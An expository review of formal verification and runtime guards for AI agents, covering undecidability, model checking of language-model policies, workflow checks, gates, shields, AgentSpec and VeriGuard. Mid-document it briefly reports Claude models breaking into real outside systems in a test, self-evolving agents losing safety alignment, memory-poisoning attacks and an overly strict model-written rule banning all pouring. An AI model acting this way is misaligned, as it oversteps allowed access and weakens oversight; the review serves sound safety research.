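A recurrent network can store a whole tape in its hidden state because the proof allows exact numbers of any length. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) shows how one hidden unit can store a text of any length. For example, a unit that multiplies its value by 10 and adds the next digit holds 314 after reading 3, 1 and 4. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains the full construction, which imitates a machine with two stacks, lists that the machine can change only at one end. One stack holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position and the other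 holds the tape to the right, so moving along the tape means moving a symbol between them. According to Chen and colleagues, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1995 that 886 hidden units are enough to simulate any Turing machine.

Chen and colleagues adapt this construction to ReLU networks. The difference between two of the network's units stays at 0 forever if the Turing machine never stops, and equals 1 at exactly one step if the machine stops. The safety claim "this difference never exceeds 0.5" is therefore true exactly when the machine runs forever. Hosseini and colleagues cite a different theorem from the same paper, about the most probable text that a network can generate. That theorem depends on softmax probabilities, which are not piecewise linear, so the result about the two units leads more directly to Hosseini and colleagues' conclusion.

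The construction also rules out a general formula for completeness thresholds. Suppose a formula could compute, from any recurrent network's description, a number of steps long enough to reveal any violation. Running the network for that many steps would then show whether the Turing machine ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every machine.

A real computer stores each hidden number in a fixed number of bits, so the table's 64 units have finitely many possible states and the theorem doesn't apply to them. An exhaustive search could decide every claim about such a network in a finite environment, but it might have to check about 10^616 memory states.

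### Precision, windows and agents

Many papers prove that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can compute anything a Turing machine can, if they may write out intermediate steps. Cui and colleagues argue that most of these proofs concern a family of models instead of one fixed model, because the window or the numerical precision grows with the input. The assumptions vary:

- *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) keeps the same weights for all inputs. It multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the input's length and doesn't round them. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that the precision must grow in proportion to the Turing machine's running time, and that the transformer takes exponentially more steps than the machine.
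- Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction works with the low precision of real models, but the depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest run it has to simulate. Each model therefore covers runs only up to a chosen limit.
- Li and Wang keep the precision and the number of parameters fixed. They lengthen the window for longer inputs, and change the numbers that encode each token's position to match.

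*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even with intermediate steps. For example, it can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of arbitrary length. Rounding makes its position codes repeat and turns very small attention weights into 0, so once inputs are long enough, it can't tell some of them apart.

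Adding an external memory changes the result. In Qiao and colleagues' agent, one transformer call determines whether to stop, another computes the next change to the memory, and a simple program writes that change. The memory has no size limit, and each cycle carries out one step of a Turing machine. The agent is therefore Turing-complete even though every number in its transformers has a fixed precision, so undecidability applies to agents of this kind as well.

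The simplicity of the program matters because, as Cui and colleagues point out, if the software around a model can run Python, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the model does. Qiao and colleagues avoid this objection by using the same few text-handling operations for every Turing machine and having the transformers supply the machine's rules. But an agent that can already run code needs no contribution from the model to have unlimited computing power.

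How the software manages context also affects what a verifier can decide. Cui and colleagues show that summarising limits the agent to a constant amount of working memory. Another method treats the context as a queue, adding a token at one end and removing one from the other, which gives the agent memory proportional to the length of its input. Each input then leads to finitely many states, but longer inputs allow more, so no fixed limit on the number of states holds for every input.

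Undecidability still leaves many individual agents provable, such as the purchasing agent with an unlimited transcript.

Verifying other agents can be as hard as proving a mathematical theorem. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an agent tests the even numbers in turn and overspends if it finds an exception. A bounded check covers only the numbers the agent reaches within the limit, but proving that the agent never overspends means proving the conjecture. A verifier could use such a proof if someone supplied it, but no general method is guaranteed to find such proofs.

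### Behaviour that changes as memory fills

An agent can also start to behave differently because its instructions are now a small part of a long text. Qiao and colleagues prove a limit on how much one token can matter. In a transformer with L layers that reads n tokens, changing any one token before the last changes the output scores by at most

C (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C is a constant that depends on the model. For a rule of 30 tokens, the limit is 30 times as large. As n grows, the limit approaches 0, so in a long enough text the model's scores would be almost the same if the rule said something else.

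The limit in this theorem rises before it falls, so the theorem doesn't show that current models forget their rules. The limit peaks when ln n equals L − 1, which is at about 29 trillion tokens for a model with 32 layers. At 1,000,000 tokens, the formula still allows a single token to have a large effect, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model follows an old rule at that length.

Qiao and colleagues ran one such experiment on long calculations. They gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, the model received the whole expression and had to answer in a single response, which could include as much written reasoning as fitted. In the other, the model worked as an agent whose memory held only the current expression. It chose the next operation and calculated the result, and a program replaced that part of the expression with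 the result. The program did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on whether the model's choices or results were right.

The agents' accuracy advantage over single responses grew with the length of the expression. At 30 operators, it was 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. Over all lengths, GLM4.5-air got 72.9% right in a single response and 83.4% as an agent. Its mathematical failures fell from 341 to 126, but failures from cut-off or badly formatted output rose from 11 to 90.

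On short expressions, the agents sometimes only matched the single response or did worse, because one wrong step can spoil the answer. The experiment supports keeping a compact, up-to-date state, but it also shows why a proof shouldn't rely on a language model to add up a long list of purchases. The models were small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

Memory can also affect whether an agent behaves safely. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience and found that their safety alignment could deteriorate as memory accumulated. The agents also introduced security vulnerabilities when they created and reused tools. These problems occurred even in agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models of the time.

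If an agent keeps its memory between tasks, a safety test that starts with empty memory covers only the first task. A proof about the hundredth task has to either allow as a starting state every memory state the first 99 tasks could produce, or show that all of those states satisfy an invariant.

### When someone else can write to the memory

An attacker can also change the memory. Ding and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker plants a false record during an ordinary session, and it takes effect long after the attacker has left. To cover such attacks, the transition rule must include everything the attacker can write. If an attacker can overwrite the purchasing agent's m, the state (100, 0) becomes reachable and the budget claim is false.

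A standard defence from reliable computing is to keep several copies. Suppose the agent stores its total three times and uses the middle value, and the attacker can overwrite one copy per step. If the agent never repairs the copies, the attacker can set two of them to 0 in two steps. The middle value is then 0, so an agent that has already spent 100 can spend more. Without repairs, the defence is sound only for runs in which the attacker overwrites at most one copy.

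Now suppose the agent also rewrites all three copies with the updated middle value at the end of every step. Each step then begins with three correct copies, and the attacker can change only one of them during the step, so the middle value is still correct. The invariant "all three copies equal s, and s is at most 100" therefore holds at the end of every step, however long the attack lasts. Without this repair, the agent would be protected against only one overwrite in the whole run.

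This guarantee fails if an attacker can change two copies in one step. It also fails if an attacker falsifies a price before the agent records it, because all three copies then contain the same wrong total.

Ding and colleagues propose five invariants for persistent memory that address some of these risks. As an agent processes a record, the record shouldn't gain authority or become available to more users or tasks, and it should stay labeled with its source. Deleting the record should also delete anything derived from it, and the agent should be able to trace and undo the record's effects. An agent that resets after every task satisfies all five automatically. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found more research on accumulating and retrieving memories than on controlling or removing them, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

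## Checking a simplified model of a language-model agent

Every neural agent in the proofs so far is tiny compared with a language model, and nobody runs these solvers on a frontier model's weights. Researchers instead check a simplified model of the agent, such as a plan it has written, the workflow around it, or a Markov chain built from its answers. The result can cover runs of any length, but it applies to the real agent only if the simplified model includes everything the agent can do.

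### How large a verified network can be

Developers of neural network verifiers compare their tools in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part in the 2025 round, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Since 2022 the benchmarks have included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the queries concern small changes to single images. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts the practical limit lower, at roughly 10 million parameters. On larger networks, verifiers tend to run out of time or produce bounds too loose to use, so current language models are effectively unverifiable.

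Transformers are even harder to verify. In the tool comparison by Marzari and colleagues, the only entry for transformers checks whether a single decision survives small changes to the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculated output bounds for transformers with 1,200 to 265,000 parameters. The largest took about 54 seconds per input, and a trillion-parameter model is almost four million times as large. The bounds were much tighter than those from simple interval propagation, but this advantage shrank as the models grew.

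The same work tested BERT-tiny, a pretrained language model with about 4 million parameters, on classifying sentences as positive or negative. It certified at least 90% of 30 samples against numerical changes of size 0.002. Each certificate covers only one sentence and changes of that size, so it doesn't cover the next sentence a user might type.

Work on larger transformers proves less about the original model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but it verifies a replacement built for one behaviour, closing quotation marks. *BlockCert* (2025) measures how closely blocks extracted from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, match the original on a set of test prompts. It does not claim a formal guarantee for all inputs.

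Treating the model as a black box avoids the problem of its size, but the number of possible inputs remains a problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that has access only to a model's answers may need a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 different ten-token prompts. Checking becomes feasible if the set of prompts the agent can receive is small, or if it has a structure that lets the verifier handle many prompts at once.

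### Turning a model's answers into a Markov chain

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* keeps the set of prompts small by making each prompt depend only on the current state of the environment. The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state after an action in the current state. The user also supplies the language model, a program that writes the prompts, a parser for the replies, and a property to check.

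One of the test environments, Frozen Lake, is a 4-by-4 grid with positions numbered from 0 to 15. The agent starts in the top left corner, at position 0, and has to reach position 15 without falling into any of the four holes. Because the ice is slippery, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Otherwise the agent slips to one side.

The program writes a prompt for position 0 that describes the grid, gives the current position and requests the name of one action. Suppose the model replies "RIGHT". The agent might move right to position 1, slip down to position 4, or slip upward into the edge and stay at 0, each with probability of about 1/3. The program records these three transitions, then queries the model about positions 1 and 4. It continues until it has an action for every position the agent can reach. If a reply contains no valid action, the parser uses a default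 or reports an error.

The environment offers four actions at each position, and the model's replies determine which one the agent takes. The result is a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, can then calculate the chance that the agent ever falls into a hole.

Let p(i) be that chance from position i. It is 1 in a hole, and 0 at the goal or anywhere else from which the agent can't reach a hole. At every other position, it is the weighted average of the values at the next positions. If the model replies "RIGHT" at position 0, for example, then

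p(0) = (p(0) + p(1) + p(4)) / 3

which simplifies to p(0) = (p(1) + p(4)) / 2. Storm solves the equations for all the positions together.

The next move depends only on the current position, so these equations contain no step count. Their solution therefore covers runs of any length, and the verifier doesn't have to unroll them step by step.

### What the check found and what it cost

The paper tested five small open models on Frozen Lake and two other tasks. In Taxi, the agent has to avoid running out of fuel, and in Stock Market it has to avoid losing all its money and stocks. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the results for neural policies trained on each task by reinforcement learning:

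| Policy | Falls into a hole | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | timeout |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained neural policy | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral appears to be the safest on the ice because it never leaves the top row. Its chain contains only four positions, none of them a hole. Given where the holes are, this is possible only if it replied "UP" every time, which makes the agent slide back and forth along that row forever without reaching the goal. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, calculated that no policy reaches the goal with a probability above 0.822, so the trained policy's risk of 0.18 is about the lowest possible for an agent that keeps trying to get there.

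Generating the language models' replies took almost all the computing time. Llama took 678 seconds to cover the 691 states it reached in Stock Market, or about one second per state. At that rate, a million states would take about 12 days if the queries ran one after another. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours to cover the 17 states of Frozen Lake. The trained policies took at most five seconds on any task.

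These models were small even in 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do. In a different test, Gross had two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write the weights of small neural networks, and Storm then checked each network as the policy. Each of the 18 networks achieved the best possible probability of success on its task, which was Frozen Lake, Stock Market or a taxi task with passengers. The agent can then run the verified network without calling the language model again.

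One of Gross's tests shows how a proof can cover too short a horizon. The six taxi networks all completed two deliveries with probability 1. Gross then checked the same networks, unchanged, on three deliveries. Four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two never completed the third. The original property did not cover anything after the second delivery, so checking it could not reveal these failures.

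Gross also found that how often a policy chooses an optimal action is a poor guide to whether it meets its requirement. Two taxi networks chose an optimal action in 39% of states but always completed both deliveries, because their mistakes didn't affect runs from the starting state. Another network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but had no chance of meeting a requirement to keep enough fuel while carrying a passenger.

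### What the word "memoryless" removes

The Frozen Lake chain is small because the prompt contains only the current position. If it also listed earlier positions, the reply could depend on them, and the verifier would need a separate state for each list. There are at most four possible next positions from anywhere on the grid, so a list of w positions has at most 16 × 4^(w−1) versions:

| Positions in the prompt | Maximum number of prompts | Time at one second per prompt |
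|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 seconds |
| 5 | 4,096 | about an hour |
| 10 | about 4.2 million | about 49 days |
| 20 | about 4.4 trillion | about 139,000 years |

If the prompt included a transcript of the whole run, it would never repeat, so the verifier would have to stop after some number of moves, k. The guarantee would then cover only those k moves instead of runs of any length. Each move has at most three outcomes once the model has chosen an action, so there could be up to 3^k histories, which is 59,049 after 10 moves and about 3.5 billion after 20.

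An agent with a compact memory takes much less computation to check. Suppose the purchasing agent uses a language model whose prompt contains only the remembered spend, m. Then there are at most 101 possible prompts. If the model proposes 7 when m is 0, a single query is enough to prove that the agent eventually buys something.

A verifier that treats the model as an oracle can't prove this, because an oracle might propose 0 forever. But the oracle approach is better for the budget claim, because the proof from s = m still holds if the model or prompts change. The verifier would have to rebuild a chain, which describes only the model and prompts that produced it.

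The chain also depends on the model always giving the same reply to the same prompt. The tool ensures this by fixing the random seed. Gross points out that a hosted model's replies may vary even at temperature 0, a setting that always selects the most likely next token. If the deployed agent samples its replies at random, a chain built from one reply per prompt leaves out part of the agent's behaviour.

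*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) handles random choices by including every action the policy could select. If a policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to position B with probability 0.2, then moving up adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the chance of going to B.

Leaving out these unlikely actions can change the result. One test used a simplified version of Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. A chain that followed only the policy's most likely actions had 8,192 states and gave a collision probability of 0. With every possible action included, the chain had 40,960 states and the collision probability was 1. An action that is rare at each step can be almost certain to occur eventually in an endless run. Checking the full chain took about 22 minutes, compared with about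 two and a half for the smaller one.

Applying this method to a language model requires the probabilities of its possible replies, which the software in the 2025 study didn't provide. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) directly applies probabilistic model checking to generated text, but only within a bound. Each new token depends on the text before it, so even two options per token give 2^k possible texts after k tokens.

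### Checking a plan or a workflow

A written plan is simpler to check than a chain because it is a fixed list of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a case study in which GPT-5 translated plans into transition systems for a model checker. When judging whether plans met their requirements, it scored 96.3% on F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms. But nobody had verified that the transition systems matched the plans' meaning. According to the survey, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. The result of checking a plan also no longer applies if the agent abandons that plan.

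Other tools check the workflow, a graph of which steps can follow which. A step may be a call to a language model, the use of a tool or an approval by a person. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from agents built with four common software frameworks. In one example, an email agent has separate branches for urgent and normal messages. A developer adds a drafting step to the normal branch but forgets to connect it to the sending step. A search of the graph finds the mistake immediately, while testing finds it only if someone tries a normal message.

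To check that a person always reviews a sensitive action, the program removes every human-review node and searches for a path from the start to the sensitive tool. Any path it finds bypasses review. For a rule about the order of actions, such as one requiring an approval between any two payments, the program runs a small automaton alongside the graph. In this example, the automaton records whether there has been an approval since the last payment. The program searches all combinations of a graph node and an automaton state.

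The number of combinations is finite, and the search needs to visit each one only once, so it covers runs of any length, even those that repeat a loop thousands of times. Xavier and colleagues report that checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows they tested, about 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human review. They wrote these workflows themselves, so the figures don't show how common such faults are in practice.

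Checking the graph is fast because it leaves out almost everything the agent remembers. In the purchasing agent's graph, a "buy" node might lead back to a "propose" node. Checking the graph can show that every purchase passes through a budget test, but not whether the agent stays within its budget, because the graph contains no prices or totals. Someone still has to prove that the test works.

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) also treats the language model as an oracle inside a finite system, and provides 23 templates for rules about memory, tools, skills and contact with people. In principle, the task is to check every possible run, but the component that performed best in the experiments analyses runs after they have finished. When the transition system comes from a single recorded run, checking it shows only whether that run broke a rule.

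Fang reports 86.67% accuracy on 15 scenarios, compared with 80% for a simpler method that checks each action against a local contract. That is a difference of one scenario. Both figures measure how well a method detects violations, so neither is a guarantee about future runs. Agentproof covers far more possible runs, but in less detail.

### What an abstraction can leave out

An abstraction that allows too much behavior can cause a false alarm, but one that allows too little can produce a false proof. Agentproof allows every branch of a workflow, regardless of which one the language model would choose. This is safe for claims that something never happens. For claims that something eventually happens (liveness), it can prove that an exit is reachable from every step, but not that the agent will ever take it, because the agent could keep going around a loop.

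Some omissions happen when the program extracts the graph. For one framework, Agentproof identifies a step's type partly from its name, so it might mistake an automatic step for human review if the name suggests it. The graph can also change after the check, since some frameworks let an agent add other agents while it runs. Xavier and colleagues note that the earlier guarantees may then no longer hold, so someone has to check the new graph.

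Another approach is to learn the model from what the agent does. *AgentGuard* (2025) builds a Markov decision process from an agent's observed behaviour and updates it during the run. The learned model can reveal behaviour the designer didn't expect, but it can't reliably describe behaviour that hasn't happened yet. For example, a model learned from the purchasing agent's first 50 steps would not include the summary that resets its remembered spending afterwards.

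### Proving the wrong specification

The incorrect proof about Aurora showed that a verifier can't check whether a formula expresses the intended rule. Language models can translate rules into a formal language, but the resulting formula can be grammatically valid and still mean the wrong thing.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Without extra training, GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. The survey gives this evidence its lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single benchmark. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do considerably better. The survey also reports that 44.4% to 86.11% of translations into temporal logic were correct, depending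 on how the system handled ambiguous requests.

Some translation errors matter only later in a run. For example, a plausible translation of the rule "an agent must look up a reservation before cancelling it" is "no cancellation happens until a lookup happens". One lookup satisfies this formula permanently, so the agent could look up reservation A at step 1 and cancel reservation B at step 500 without looking it up. A verifier might correctly prove the formula even though the agent breaks the intended rule hundreds of times.

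The correct version applies the condition separately to each reservation. People can catch such mistakes by testing a formula on a few example runs they have already labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Here, the run "look up A, then cancel B" would expose the problem. But this method finds only the mistakes that someone thinks to test for, and a more powerful solver doesn't help find the others.

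### When the environment is not what the model assumes

A false assumption about the environment can invalidate a proof even if the agent's model and the specification are right. In Frozen Lake, the agent never slips in the direction opposite to its intended move. A policy that always chooses "UP" therefore keeps it in the top row, with no chance of falling into a hole. Even a one-in-a-million chance of slipping backwards at each step would raise the probability of eventually falling in from 0 to almost 1. A test of 1,000 moves would probably not reveal the difference.

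*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems.

A proof that assumes isolation can't show that the isolation is real. Engineers have to check that separately, and the check has to remain valid for as long as the agent runs.

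### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes basing AI safety on proofs of this kind. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. In the small Frozen Lake example, the grid with its slipping probabilities is the world model, the rule about holes is the safety specification, and Storm is the verifier.

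Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification won't work for the most serious threats. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only to the extent that those symbols describe the world accurately. Dickson argues that most of the threats people worry about are too complex to model well enough, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. For example, to prove that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone, a verifier would need a far better model of the human body than anyone has. Dickson also doubts that AI will make such modelling practical in time to help.

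*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) is a reply by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal. She stresses that the guarantees are relative to a model and don't have to amount to certainty about the world. She also argues that the approach is useful in limited domains, where a complete model of the world isn't necessary.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to avoid relying on a single world model. Their method weights many possible theories of the world by how well they fit the evidence, then estimates harm using a plausible but pessimistic one. This protects against choosing the wrong theory, but it doesn't help if all the theories leave out the same danger.

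The disagreement is partly about how accurate a world model has to be. For a safety proof, the model can be imprecise as long as it allows everything that might really happen. For example, the purchasing agent's model can allow a colleague to spend any amount up to 20, and reserve 20 from the budget, without predicting what the colleague will spend. The proof then holds if the bank enforces the colleague's limit.

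This approach becomes much less useful when the agent has open access to the internet. A model that allows every possible response from other people and programs will usually allow a harmful outcome, so the verifier can't prove much. Ruling out some of those responses makes a proof possible, but the excluded responses may still happen. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for claims about an agent's effects on society at large but much weaker for claims about payments or permissions that pass through a known program.

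Newer results have weakened Dickson's doubts that AI can help with proofs, but not the doubts that it can help with world models. In 2026, Su and colleagues showed that a language model could find facts that let solvers complete hardware proofs that established tools could not. Gross's language models wrote policies that passed an exact check. In both cases, people supplied the description of the system or environment, and Gross's largest environment had only 16,496 states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

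## Keeping the guarantee outside the agent

A proof about a model of an agent fails if the agent can do something the model leaves out. One way to avoid this is to prove properties of a much smaller program, called a gate, that sits between the agent and its tools and allows or refuses each action the agent proposes. The proof assumes the agent may propose any action at any time, so it holds regardless of the language model's size or the contents of its memory.

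### A ledger the agent can't change

Suppose the purchasing agent can pay only through a gate. The gate keeps its own ledger, g, of how much it has paid out, starting at 0. When the agent proposes a price p, the gate checks whether g + p is at most 100. If so, it makes the payment, adding p to both s and g. Otherwise it blocks the payment, and neither number changes. The agent still has a remembered spend, m, but the gate never reads it.

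The inductive invariant is now "s = g, and g is at most 100". It holds at the start, when both numbers are 0. An approved purchase adds the same amount to both and keeps g within the limit, and a refusal changes neither. The agent can change m in any way without affecting the invariant, because m doesn't appear in it. One step of induction therefore proves the budget claim for runs of any length.

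This proof still holds when the summary omits the spending. If the agent has spent 100, forgets this at step 50 and proposes spending 10 more at step 51, the gate refuses because the total of 110 would exceed the budget. An attacker who overwrites m can't make the agent exceed the budget either, so engineers need to protect only g.

The earlier proofs assumed that p was a whole number from 0 to 10. Because the agent may propose anything, the gate now has to check this itself and refuse any other request. It also has to check and record each purchase as one indivisible operation, so that it never checks two simultaneous requests against the same old total. The gate should record each purchase before it is paid for, in case the computer crashes between the two steps. A crash then leaves g larger than s, and the looser invariant "s is at most g, and g is at most 100" still holds.

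The proof covers only spending that passes through the gate. If a colleague pays from the same account, or a shop charges more than the agreed price, s can exceed 100 while g stays below it. Engineers have to establish separately that the gate controls every payment for as long as the agent runs. The gate also can't check whether the budget rule is the right rule, or whether anyone wanted the things the agent bought.

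### What a gate can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of this approach for monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it just before it breaks a rule. Because such a monitor can use only the steps in the run so far, it can enforce a rule only if every violation appears after a finite number of steps and nothing later can undo it. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

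Schneider describes the monitors as security automata, which have a set of states and specify, for each state, which steps are acceptable and which state follows. If the program attempts a step with no transition, the monitor halts it. For the budget, the states are the numbers from 0 to 100, and a purchase of p leads from g to g + p. State 95 has no transition for a purchase of 10. This resembles the automaton that Agentproof runs alongside a workflow graph, except that a security automaton follows the agent's actions as they happen.

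The automaton's state holds only the history that the rule needs. A budget rule needs one number, however many purchases the agent has made. The rule "look up a reservation before cancelling it" needs a list of the reservations looked up so far, which can keep growing. But the gate stores this list, so it doesn't have to fit in the language model's context window, and summarizing the context can't remove entries from it. The stored history does have to be accurate, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats reliable records of where data came from as a prerequisite for enforcing rules that depend on history.

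A gate that can only refuse actions can't enforce a liveness property such as "the agent eventually buys something". An agent that has only proposed 0 so far hasn't broken the rule, and refusing its proposals wouldn't produce a purchase. The gate also can't enforce some safety properties, such as "the agent buys something within an hour", because it can't stop time from passing.

A gate can, however, control when the agent is allowed to finish. One rule in *Soteria* requires an agent that has written a file to read it back. When the agent tries to finish, the system checks whether the agent still has any such duties. This enforces the safety property "the agent never finishes with a file it hasn't read back", although the agent might never finish. The system also checks the agent's plan beforehand to confirm that every path to a successful end includes the required reading.

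### Computing a shield from a model

The budget gate can wait to refuse until a purchase would exceed the budget, because refusing a purchase always keeps the total where it is. In other systems, a gate has to intervene earlier. Suppose the agent can also take out a subscription that is free at first but charges 5 on each of the next three steps and can't be cancelled. If the agent subscribes after spending 98, a gate that checks only the current price will approve the subscription because that price is 0. The next charge then brings the total to 103.

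A shield is a gate that avoids such traps by using a model of the environment. Let r be the number of subscription charges still to come, and suppose the agent can have only one subscription at a time. The computation starts with every state in which g is at most 100. It then repeatedly removes the states from which the shield can't be sure of staying in the set, even if it refuses everything:

- The first round removes states with at least one charge to come and g above 95.
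- The second removes states with at least two charges to come and g above 90.
- The third removes states with three charges to come and g above 85.
- The fourth removes nothing, so the computation stops.

The remaining states are those in which g + 5r is at most 100. The shield allows an action only if every state that could follow is in this set. The agent can therefore subscribe only if it has spent at most 85. Refusing everything keeps the state in the set, so the shield always has a safe choice, and the guarantee covers runs of any length.

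Like any proof about an environment, the guarantee depends on the model of that environment. If the subscription could charge 6 instead of 5, the shield would allow it too late. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with discrete states. Nobody has a complete model of the websites and people that a language-model agent deals with, so most gates for these agents enforce rules written by people or by language models.

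### AgentSpec and the next action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a simple language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have a language model reconsider what to do. This last response gives no firm guarantee, since it depends on the model's answer.

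An AgentSpec rule about an action normally uses only the current state and the proposed action. The code behind each condition can read the history of the run, so a programmer could write a condition that adds up earlier purchases. But the rule language has no words for "before", "since" or "in total", and AgentSpec doesn't keep running totals itself. Wang and colleagues test AgentSpec but don't prove that the rules or the code behind them are correct.

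In one test of AgentSpec, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions. The agent refused many of them but tried to run 422 programs, and AgentSpec flagged 333 of those. In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent's programs didn't contain the requested risk. Excluding those two categories, AgentSpec flagged 91% of the programs.

Another test used a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. Adding rules stopped it from carrying out any of them, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules' conditions took only a few milliseconds. However, people had written the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the approach handles unfamiliar hazards.

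When a language model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky programs in cases the model hadn't seen. Some rules were too strict. Given the vague requirement not to pour liquids in unsafe ways, the model banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

*Soteria* later used AgentSpec for comparison on customer-service and file-handling tasks. On airline tasks, AgentSpec reduced GPT-5.4-mini's violations from 29 to 8. On the file-handling tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 committed 33 violations without AgentSpec and 35 with it. The benefit evidently depends on whether the rules that matter in a task can be written as conditions on the next action.

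### VeriGuard and its unproved inputs

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof. A language model turns a safety request into a Python function that approves or refuses actions. It also writes a precondition, which must be true before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. The system tests the function and then passes it to Nagini, a program verifier. If Nagini finds a possible violation, the language model revises the function and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

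For the purchasing agent, the function might take a total and a price and return "approve" only if their sum is at most 100. Nagini could prove that this holds for every total and price. In VeriGuard, a second language model supplies these inputs from the agent's prompt, output and other available context. If a summary has omitted the earlier spending, this model may enter 0 as the total, and the proved function will correctly calculate that another purchase of 10 is within the limit.

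So the proof covers the function but not the information it receives. A VeriGuard rule can refer to earlier events only if they still appear in the text the second model reads and that model reads them correctly. Connecting the function to a ledger kept by ordinary code would close this gap for the budget rule. Miculicich and colleagues chose a language model to extract the information because the agent's data may be unstructured and fixed code would be less flexible.

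On a benchmark of attacks that try to make agents misuse their tools, 51.9% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. Under attack, these agents completed 63.3% of their original tasks with VeriGuard and 42.1% without a defence, compared with 61.7% when nobody attacked them. Claude Sonnet 4 completed slightly fewer tasks with VeriGuard (85.1%) than without it (89.0%).

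These results don't show how much the proof contributes. A simpler guard that used a language model to check whether each action followed the policy also stopped every attack, although agents using it completed only 40.2% of their tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached 0 before they added formal verification.

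Their comparison of responses to a violation is more informative about task success:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Warn the agent and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Warn the agent and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

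All five responses use the same policies. Explaining the refusal to the agent raised task completion by almost 19 percentage points compared with silently blocking the tool call, without reducing protection.

### Labels that record where data came from

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES track a different part of the agent's history. They address prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or web page. Each piece of data carries labels that the gate uses to decide whether a tool may receive it.

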